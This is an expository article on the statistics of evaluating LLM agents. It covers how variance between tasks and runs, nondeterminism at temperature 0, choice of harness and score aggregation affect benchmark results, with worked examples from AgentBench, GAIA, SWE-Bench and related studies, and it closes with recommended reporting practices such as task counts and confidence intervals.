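Running 20 tasks ten times each takes as many runs as running 200 tasks once, but the standard error is two and a half times as large. Even with unlimited runs, 20 tasks give a larger standard error than 50 tasks run once.

Extra runs help more when two agents attempt the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel and most of the remaining noise may come from chance variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds this pattern in most of the language-model tests it examines. On HumanEval, for example, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models with one run per problem must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, or 8 points in a paired one. A paired test that averages many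 runs can detect gaps of 2 to 4 points. The gain is largest for similar models, such as two versions from the same training process, and should be smaller for agents that are good at different tasks.

### Repeated runs are not separate tasks

Running 20 tasks ten times gives 200 results, but using 200 as the sample size in the formula for the standard error is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent, so that *B* is 0. Otherwise, repeated runs add less information than new tasks would, because ten runs of a task the agent can't do will mostly fail. In the example above, using 200 would give a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 8.9.

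The opposite mistake is to calculate the error only from the spread between runs, which leaves out *B*. With 50 tasks and three runs each, this would give an error of 2.6 points instead of 6.1. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds intervals of this kind in several agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and advises readers to treat them as lower bounds. They do estimate how much the score would change if the same agent repeated the same tasks.

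Researchers can avoid both mistakes by averaging each task's runs first, then calculating the standard error from the *n* task averages. This standard error includes *B* and the right share of *W*.

### Intraclass correlation on GAIA and FRAMES

The balance between *B* and *W* determines how useful extra runs are. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses it as one number:

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

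The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard for it. Running *n* tasks an unlimited number of times estimates the agent's average score as precisely as running *n*/ICC tasks once.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on two sets of questions. GAIA has 165 questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require reasoning and tools. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, and they drew 50 of these questions at random. They ran most agents 64 times on each question, and another model judged the answers. The table shows their results for two agents with web search. The last column, calculated from their figures, is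 2*W*, the chance that two runs of the same question have different results.

| Test | Agent | Success rate | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
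| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

In most rows, running each task an unlimited number of times would improve precision as much as using 1.3 to 2 times as many tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend more questions and fewer repeats when the total number of runs is fixed. In their example, 100 questions with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each.

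Mustahsan and colleagues are less convincing when they interpret the ICC as a measure of reliability. GPT-4o's runs disagree less often on GAIA level 3 than anywhere else in the table, because it fails nearly all of the questions. They call its single-run results there "essentially unreliable" because the ICC is 0.30, but the ICC is low because the questions barely differ in difficulty for an agent that can't answer them. GPT-5's ICC on the same questions is twice as high, even though its runs disagree twice as often. Whether a gain in accuracy is real depends on its standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but a better agent can have a lower ICC simply because more questions have become easy for it.

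They recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Their estimate of the ICC settles at those numbers, but a precise success rate may need fewer runs or, more often, more tasks. The estimate also settles more slowly than necessary because their formula for *B* uses the variance of the task averages, which still contains *W*/*k*. As a result, the estimated ICC starts too high and falls as runs accumulate. For GPT-4o on level 3, it falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Subtracting *W*/*k*, a standard correction, would remove much of this drift.

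The same paper gives a standard error formula that counts every run as a separate task. For GPT-5 on the 26 level 3 questions, that formula would give a 95% interval of 44.2% plus or minus 2.4 points. The interval in the results table is almost seven times as wide, from 28.1% to 60.4%, so Mustahsan and colleagues evidently calculated it correctly, from the question averages.

### Why temperature 0 leaves some randomness

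A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. Liu and colleagues used this setting to try to make AgentBench's results reproducible.

The probabilities can still change slightly. Computers round the results of calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one is more likely. The agent then continues from different text and may choose a different action, which can lead to a different reply. Websites and other tools can also respond differently from one run to the next.

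*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 on the same software bug. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change a model's score. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same agent software. The lower score is no more reproducible than the higher one, and few people would choose to run the model at that setting.

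### How far apart identical runs are

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, on the 500 bugs of SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each configuration ten times on every bug, for 60,000 runs in total. The highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and it was about as large at temperature 0.

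Five hundred tasks is a lot for an agent benchmark. Because *W* is divided by the number of tasks, the same agents' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points on 50 tasks and 7.5 points on 20. *ReFold* (2026), which tests ways of shortening an agent's history, repeats seven configurations at temperature 0 on 50 tasks. The number of solved tasks changed by one to three in six of them and rose from 17 to 25 in the seventh. The average difference was six points, close to the roughly five points implied by the larger study. An unchanged agent can therefore appear to improve by more than many papers claim for a new method.

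The change in a total score can understate how many tasks changed result. One ReFold configuration went from 37 solved tasks to 39, but it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed three it had solved. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model repeated them at temperature 0.

Differences between runs don't always change a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to speed up programs, ran eight agents three times, and the same agents came first, second and last each time. The standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, but three scores are too few to tell which agents are more consistent. Counting how often runs of the same task agree is much more informative. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calculates that, with 100 tasks and five runs each, an estimate of the variation between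 runs has a variance about 500 times lower when it is based on the individual tasks than when it is based on the five overall scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. These estimates assume the same 500 tasks in every run, so they apply to showing that one agent is better on those bugs. A claim about other bugs would also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

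In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of model and agent software 52 times each on this single task. Runs of the same pairing typically varied more than the six pairings' averages did, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and even then the result would apply only to this task.

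### Success in every run: pass^k

Someone who relies on an agent for customer service may care less about its average than about whether it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced a measure of this called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

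C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With *k* = 1, pass^k is the ordinary success rate. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, so it rises with *k* while pass^k falls.

Suppose agent A always completes 60% of the tasks and never completes the rest, and agent B has a 70% chance on every task. B has the higher success rate, but its pass^3 is only 34% (0.7³), while A's is 60%. We therefore can't calculate pass^k from the success rate alone. For two runs, the missing information is the variance between tasks:

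pass^2 = *p*² + *B*

For GPT-5 on GAIA level 3, this gives about 36%, compared with a success rate of 44%.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-Bench bugs on average when run with the agent software used in its training. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. Results on individual tasks can vary even when the average is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its score on a 100-point index had a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on half of the 32 test points, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

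With few runs, the estimate of pass^k, the probability that *k* runs all succeed, depends on the formula used. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks, also gives a simpler formula that raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, but its estimates are too high on average. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, it gives a pass^3 of 22%, although only one of the ten possible groups of three runs (10%) contains three successes.

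Princeton University's *Methodology* for its agent leaderboard defines outcome consistency with a formula equivalent to the share of tasks on which all runs have the same outcome. An agent that fails every task in every run therefore gets the highest possible consistency score, even though its pass^k is 0.

### The same models in two papers

The effect of changing the setup is harder to estimate because papers rarely vary it on purpose, but different papers sometimes test the same model on what looks like the same environment. AgentBench (Liu and colleagues) and AgentTuning (Zeng and colleagues) both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 300 database tasks. The model scored 36.7 in AgentBench and 15.0 in AgentTuning, or 110 completed tasks against 45. Even if the two papers had used entirely different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so the gap of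 21.7 points is far too large to be chance.

The other scores narrow down the possible causes. GPT-4's database score is almost the same in both papers (32.0 and 33.7), so the tasks did not become harder for every model. GPT-3.5's score on the operating system tasks is 32.6 in both, so the model was not generally worse. The cause probably affected how GPT-3.5 in particular handled the database tasks. Output format is one possible cause, since more than half of all database runs in AgentBench ended because the environment could not read the model's output. A small change in the prompt or in the program that reads the answers could have made many of GPT-3.5's answers invalid without affecting GPT-4's. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

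AgentTuning reports a score of 30.6 for AgentLM-7B on the database tasks. That is twice the score it reports for GPT-3.5 but lower than GPT-3.5's score in AgentBench, so whether AgentLM-7B outperforms GPT-3.5 depends on which GPT-3.5 score is used.

AgentLM-7B scored 84.0 on 50 household tasks in AgentTuning and 71.0 on 200 in AgentGym. The 95% interval for this 13-point gap runs from about −1 to 23 points, so the choice of tasks could account for all of it. The setup may also have contributed, for example because the prompts in AgentGym gave AgentLM-7B no worked examples. We can't separate these effects with only two scores.

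### Different agent software

Changing the test setup can shift scores by more than most gaps between neighbouring rows. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their three models with a minimal program of their own and with R2E-Gym, the software used in DeepSWE-preview's training. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 63.5% to 31.4% with the minimal program, but by only 34.9% to 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Access to tools can matter as much. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini's score on a materials-science benchmark fell from 74% to 38% without tools.

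In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set out to compare AI agents under common conditions. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They found that earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had tested four or more of the listed models with the same agent software on only two of the nine benchmarks.

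On a benchmark of live websites, Claude models did better with a program called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's did better with one called SeeAct. A table that used only one of the two would favour one company's models. Cost varied even more than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared software written for one benchmark with a general-purpose agent. The specialised software was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The second result could easily be chance. If the programs were equally good and the 12 comparisons were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The comparisons share the same tasks, which makes such a split more likely.

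Messing treats the choice of harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, as a separate source of error, using 22,198 runs of 17 models with six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After accounting for each harness's general effect on all models, a model's score in a particular harness was typically 3.5 points higher or lower than expected. Two equally good models could therefore easily differ by five points in one harness, however many tasks the test contained. The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only variation between repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing added the variation from tasks and harnesses, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but the published intervals made the ranking look more certain than it was.

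The effect also appears outside agent tests. When language models rated safety or political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Messing's figure as 40% to 60%, but the current version of Messing's paper gives 53% to 70%. More data can make the problem worse. With 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time, because adding data narrowed them around a result specific to that judge and prompt.

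Using the same software for every model doesn't guarantee a fair test. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results from one customer-service agent after discovering that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. They also found that some companies replace a model without changing its name, so a later test under the same name may involve a different model. Scores can also change between versions of one paper. The 2025 version lists o4-mini at 27% and GPT-5 at 30% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but the conference version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists both at 30%.

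## How uncertain the overall score is

Chance errors in the column scores carry over into any score that combines them. In AgentBench, Claude 2 has an overall score of 2.49 and Claude 1.3 has 2.44. Each completed household task adds two points to its column and 0.019 to the overall score. If Claude 1.3 had completed 32 household tasks instead of 29, it would have ranked above Claude 2.

### From column errors to the overall score

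An overall score of this kind is a weighted sum of the *K* column scores. If the tasks in each environment are separate random draws, the errors in the columns are independent and

variance of the overall score = *w*₁² × SE₁² + … + *w*_K² × SE_K²

where *w* is a column's weight and SE its standard error. AgentBench's weights are 1/(8*m*), with *m* the divisor, so a column with success rate *p* and *n* tasks contributes

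*p*(1 − *p*) / (64 × *m*² × *n*)

with *p* and *m* both written as fractions. A column contributes a lot if it has few tasks, and even more if it has a small divisor, because the divisor is squared. The puzzles have 50 tasks and a divisor of 3.5, while web shopping has 200 tasks and a divisor of 30.7. The same variation between tasks therefore counts about 300 times as much in the puzzles.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that the formula underestimates the variance if the column scores are positively correlated. Columns with separate sets of tasks can still be correlated if they share a fault, such as a program that misreads the agent's output.

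### Claude 2 against Claude 1.3

To apply the formula, we need to know which columns are pass/fail. The unclear one is the card game, whose metric has two names in the AgentBench paper. Liu and colleagues define it in their appendix:

reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate

The damage rate is the damage the agent inflicts relative to total health. The final score is the average over two versions of the game, and in one of them players also guess the identity of their opponent's cards. The column therefore shows a graded reward, and an agent can earn some of it in games it loses.

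For graded columns, *p*(1 − *p*) is only an upper limit on the variance. The table uses this limit for Claude 2, on the assumption that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and each column is an average over its tasks.

| Environment | Tasks | Score | Largest standard error, in points | Effect on overall score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 0.037 | 3% |
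| Database | 300 | 27.3 | 2.6 | 0.025 | 1% |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 0.036 | 3% |
| Card game | 20 | 55.5 | 11.1 | 0.116 | 33% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.140 | 48% |
| Household | 50 | 54.0 | 7.0 | 0.068 | 11% |
| Web shopping | 200 | 61.4 | 3.4 | 0.014 | under 1% |
| Web browsing | 177 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Overall | 1,091 | 2.49 | | 0.20 | 100% |

The standard error of Claude 2's overall score is at most about 0.20. The puzzles and card games make up 6% of the tasks but account for 80% of this variance. Doubling these two test sets would take 70 more tasks and lower the figure to 0.16. Doubling the database test set would take 300 more tasks and lower it by less than 0.001. (The standard error of 0 for web browsing is too optimistic, but a more realistic value would barely change the total.)

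Claude 1.3's standard error is also at most about 0.20, so the standard error of the difference is at most 0.29, almost six times Claude 2's lead. GPT-4 leads Claude 2 by 1.52, with a standard error of at most 0.31, so chance in which tasks were chosen is very unlikely to explain that gap.

These are upper bounds, and a paired analysis could lower them. We can calculate the largest possible reduction for the three pass/fail columns (operating system, database and household). It occurs if, in each column, the agent with the lower score never completes a task that the other fails. Even then, and even if the other five columns had no error, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04. A lead would have to be about 0.08 to be significant, so a lead of 0.05 would not be significant even with the results for individual tasks.

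Dividing by the pool's averages also makes the score noisier. Claude 2's largest standard error is 8% of its overall score, compared with 6% for its mean per environment and 4% for its mean per task.

### New tasks or new environments

These standard errors describe how the score might change with new tasks in the same eight environments. A claim about agents in general also covers new environments, so its uncertainty also depends on how much an agent's lead varies between environments. After division, Claude 2's lead over Claude 1.3 ranges from +1.22 in the card game to −2.16 in web browsing. Without web browsing, its lead in the overall score would be 0.36 instead of 0.05.

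The eight leads have a standard deviation of 1.00, so if we treat them as a random sample, the standard error of their mean is 0.35. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −0.79 to 0.88, using a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96 because there are only eight values. The same calculation gives 0.74 to 2.29 for GPT-4's lead over Claude 2, so that lead is clear on either question.

The answers to the two questions differ more in AgentGym. AgentEvol and the stronger imitation baseline have almost the same plain mean over the eleven columns. For new tasks in the same environments, the standard error of their difference is at most 2.8 points, and the five columns with 20 or 25 tasks contribute 85% of that variance. For new environments, the standard error is 7.1 points, because AgentEvol leads by 55 points on films and trails by 36 in science. Testing on unlimited tasks in the same eleven environments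 would only reduce this standard error to about 6.5 points.

The figures for new environments are rough at best, because the eight or eleven environments were not chosen at random and an interval calculated from the table can't show whether that choice was biased.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much new tasks and new benchmarks each add to the reliability of scores. Reliability here is the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. The estimates use 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, treated as a sample of the kinds of benchmark now in use. With the total number of tasks fixed, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding benchmarks averages out a model's particular advantage on any one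 of them, which adding tasks to that benchmark would only measure more precisely. The projection comes from a fitted statistical model and applies only to new benchmarks that resemble the old ones.

### Resampling tasks and resampling environments

The bootstrap can address either question, depending on what we resample. For new tasks in the same environments, we draw tasks with replacement within each environment, keeping the number in each fixed, and recalculate the overall score. To compare two agents, we use the same drawn tasks for both. For new environments, we first draw environments with replacement, then tasks within them. With AgentBench's eight environments, about a third of these resamples would leave out web browsing, and Claude 2 would lead in almost all of those.

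If researchers repeat each task, they should resample tasks and not single runs, because repeated runs are not independent tasks.

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the first kind of resampling in *AgentHPOBench*. They asked agents to tune the settings of 30 machine-learning experiments from seven research categories. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting result, and 1 means the agent matched or beat a published result. They resampled the tasks 20,000 times, keeping the number in each category fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 (interval 0.26 to 0.54) and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31 (interval 0.17 to 0.43). These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21.

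That interval is probably a little too narrow. Resampling underestimates the variance of small groups, and the categories have only two to seven tasks each. If scores vary equally in all categories, the interval should be about 14% wider, and it would then barely include zero. The interval also leaves out variation between runs, because Huai and colleagues ran these two agents only once.

One category, graph learning, also supplies 39% of the lead, and its two tasks use the same dataset. If we give the seven categories equal weight and treat them as the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by 0.13, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.34. There is therefore only weak evidence that it would also lead in new kinds of experiment.

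### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers met similar problems earlier, when they compared algorithms on dozens of video games with only a few runs of each. Each run meant training the algorithm from scratch, which is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had used three or five runs. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small sets of those runs to see how much the results could vary.

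Papers usually compared the algorithms by their median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues found that this median needs 50 to 100 runs to be reasonably precise, and that it is biased when runs are few. For the algorithm SPR, the bias with five runs was about a third of SPR's average improvement over a competitor. The published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, mainly because CURL's developers reported scores in a more favourable way.

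On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. On another benchmark, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of scoring higher on a randomly chosen task.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single extreme game affects it much less than it affects the mean. On a larger set of Atari games, for example, two algorithms reached more than 50 times the human score in one game, which raised their means a lot. The interquartile mean also has much narrower intervals than the median. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the intervals by resampling runs within each game, which works well with ten runs but gives intervals that are too narrow with three. Because the games stay fixed,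 the intervals don't measure uncertainty about performance on new games.

The interquartile mean suits tables of agents less well. With pass/fail results, it is 0 for any success rate up to 25% and 100 for any rate from 75% up, so it removes differences among weak agents and among strong ones. We could instead apply it to the eight rescaled column scores, keeping the middle four. Claude 2 would then lead Claude 1.3 by 2.37 to 2.28, but Claude 2's 0 in web browsing would be dropped, and the two averages would cover partly different environments.

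### Pulling small columns towards the group mean

A hierarchical model keeps every column but trusts small ones less. Longjohn and colleagues describe a version for pass/fail results in which an agent's true success rates in different environments come from a common Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. If the agent completes *x* of *n* tasks, the estimate of its true rate is

(*x* + *α*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

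The estimate lies between the observed rate and the group mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 5, so the group mean is 50% and counts as much as ten extra tasks. An agent that completes 18 of 20 tasks gets an estimate of 77%, while one that completes 180 of 200 gets 88%. In practice, the model estimates *α* and *β* from all of the agent's columns.

Survey statisticians use the same idea when a large survey has few respondents in some districts. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI tests that spread a limited number of graded answers over many categories. If the environments resemble each other, the estimates are more accurate on average than the raw rates.

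The model's estimate can be wrong for an environment that differs from the rest. If an agent can't operate a certain tool at all and fails all 20 tasks, the formula above still gives it a success rate of 17%. The columns also need to measure the same kind of thing, because it makes little sense to pull a success rate towards an average that includes WebShop rewards and F1 scores.

A strong prior can also determine the result by itself, as in a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues. Model A's true accuracy is 50% on all three tests. Model B's is 52.5% on the first test, which has only 200 questions, and 50% on the other two. On the first test, A answers 100 questions correctly and B answers 115. The bootstrap interval for the difference in their averages includes zero, while the hierarchical model's interval favours B, which Longjohn and colleagues count as a success for the hierarchical model.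 Its prior puts B at 52.5% and A at 50%, and has as much weight as 4,000 questions. If both A and B had answered 100 questions correctly, B's estimated lead would have been 1.2 points instead of 1.3, and the interval would still have excluded zero.

Their hierarchical model gave nearly the same results as the bootstrap when it used a weak prior and real test sets of at least 711 images. Such a model makes the most difference when samples are small, which is also when its assumptions matter most.

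There is some evidence that these statistical models can improve rankings. Hardy and colleagues used one to estimate each AI model's general ability from the nine benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average Kendall correlation was 0.79, versus 0.46 for a ranking by simple means. However, three of the four comparisons include only six or seven AI models, and the intervals are very wide.

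### Reporting a range of ranks

A single rank, such as "second", hides all of this uncertainty, so several recent papers report a range of ranks instead. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test every pair of models and apply the Holm correction. If 1 is the best rank and *N* is the number of models, then

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

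worst possible rank = *N* − number of models that are significantly worse

The table applies this to AgentBench's eight commercial models. It uses unpaired tests and the largest possible standard errors, so the ranges would probably be narrower with results for individual tasks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes ranges valid for one model at a time from ranges valid for all models at once. The table gives both at the 95% level.

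| Model | Overall score | Largest standard error | Range for this model alone | Range valid for all models at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 2.49 | 0.20 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2.44 | 0.20 | 2–4 | 2–6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.71 | 0.16 | 4–8 | 2–8 |
| Claude Instant | 1.60 | 0.20 | 5–8 | 3–8 |
| chat-bison-001 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
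| text-davinci-002 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 5–8 | 5–8 |

Only GPT-4 has a definite rank. Readers of the whole table need the wider ranges, though the narrower range is enough for someone interested only in Claude 2.

Bootstrap ranges are less reliable when some models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with such ties, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from pairwise tests. Leaderboards that readers check repeatedly while results arrive need even wider ranges. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulates 200 checks of six equally accurate models, and ordinary ranges with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of cases.

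The ranges of possible ranks also depend on whether the claim is about new tasks or new environments. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 versions of the prompt. Counting every answer as a separate observation gave each model a single possible rank, but treating the subjects as the sample made the ranges overlap, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

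Their first paper also gives a method for predicting an agent's rank in a new environment. For each agent, the method calculates a range of ranks in every existing environment, sorts the lower and upper limits, and discards the most extreme ones. It assumes the new environment comes from the same distribution as the old ones. With eight environments, it can't guarantee that the predicted range will contain the agent's new rank more than 78% of the time, unless the range includes every possible rank. A useful 95% range would require at least 39 environments, no matter how many tasks each contained.

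## Reporting practices that make mixed tables more or less reliable

To compute the intervals and ranges of ranks above, a reader needs each column's metric, number of tasks and scores. Many papers leave out some of this, and few report any intervals.

### What agent papers report

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers. According to an appendix reviewing earlier agent benchmarks, SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld published scores without formal confidence intervals or significance tests, while BrowserGym reported uncertainty. This description fits AgentBench, whose main table has one score per model and environment, from one run of each task. The review covers only a few influential papers, so we can't use it to estimate how common this omission is.

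A much larger review suggests that the pattern is general. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 experts to review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample covers all kinds of language-model tests. The reviewers often had to make judgment calls, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even if the true share is somewhat higher than 16.0%, most of these papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty.

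In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of the benchmark, the agent software, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failure. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four older tests without agents averaged 0.66. AgentBench had the highest score of the eight, 0.70, partly because it counts failures by cause. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents. A single auditor did all the scoring, so the averages are rough.

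Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Metric, number of tasks and scoring rule

The easiest improvement is to print the metric and the number of tasks at the top of every column, as in "WebShop, average reward, *n* = 200". This adds only one line, and readers can then see which columns they can compare and roughly how far to trust them.

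The number of tasks tested matters because researchers often use only part of a benchmark. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, WebArena 812 and OSWorld 369, and running a full set can cost thousands of dollars per model. Testing a sample is sensible, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that some papers don't say they did this or don't explain how they chose the tasks.

Even a benchmark's name can be ambiguous. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 0.994 score for GPT-5 "on MATH", which is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. They built a database that links every score to a specific test, subset and metric.

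Readers also need to know the scoring rule behind a percentage. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list the metric and rule for each of AgentTime's 18 benchmarks in an appendix. Eleven define pass and fail, and AgentTime uses those definitions unchanged. For the other seven, it keeps the original score without setting a pass mark. It converts any score with a fixed range into a percentage, counting a pass as 100% and a fail as 0%. Two benchmarks, ALE-Bench and YC-Bench, have no common range across tasks, so the paper compares their scores only within a task.

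These rules let a reader work out what each percentage means, but they don't make the percentages equivalent. AgentTime's scores still aren't comparable with those in other papers, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits and budgets. A table should show such changes next to the benchmark's name.

Averages also depend on how a paper scores runs that crash. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of space-mission planning, includes an attempt that failed because the software couldn't find the model. It scores that attempt as 0, so the agent averages 43.8 over five problems. Without the attempt, the average would be 54.8. FLYAOC also scores failed and empty runs as 0. Scoring a software failure like the one in *AstroAgentBench* as 0 penalizes the agent for something it didn't cause, but leaving such failures out makes it easy to discard inconvenient results.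 Either rule can be reasonable if the paper states it.

### Counts, intervals and results for each task

The count is the most useful thing to print in a pass/fail column. A reader who sees "19 of 20" can calculate any interval described above and can tell that the test set is small. For a graded column, the paper needs to give an interval or the standard deviation of the task scores, because readers can otherwise calculate only an upper limit on the uncertainty.

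When each task is run more than once, the interval should be based on the average for each task. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, does this with three runs per task.

Results for each task are even more useful because they allow paired tests and let readers recalculate the overall score with other weights. Zhang and Mei's team released the agents' predictions for FLYAOC with the scoring code, so anyone can reproduce the tables without paying to run a model. The main risk of publishing full transcripts is that later models may learn the answers from them. A file with only task numbers, agent names and scores avoids most of that risk.

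*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that can do the calculations from such a file. It takes a table in which each row gives the task, model and score for one result, and optionally the benchmark and run number. The library calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, runs paired tests, applies the Holm correction and estimates how many tasks a comparison needs.

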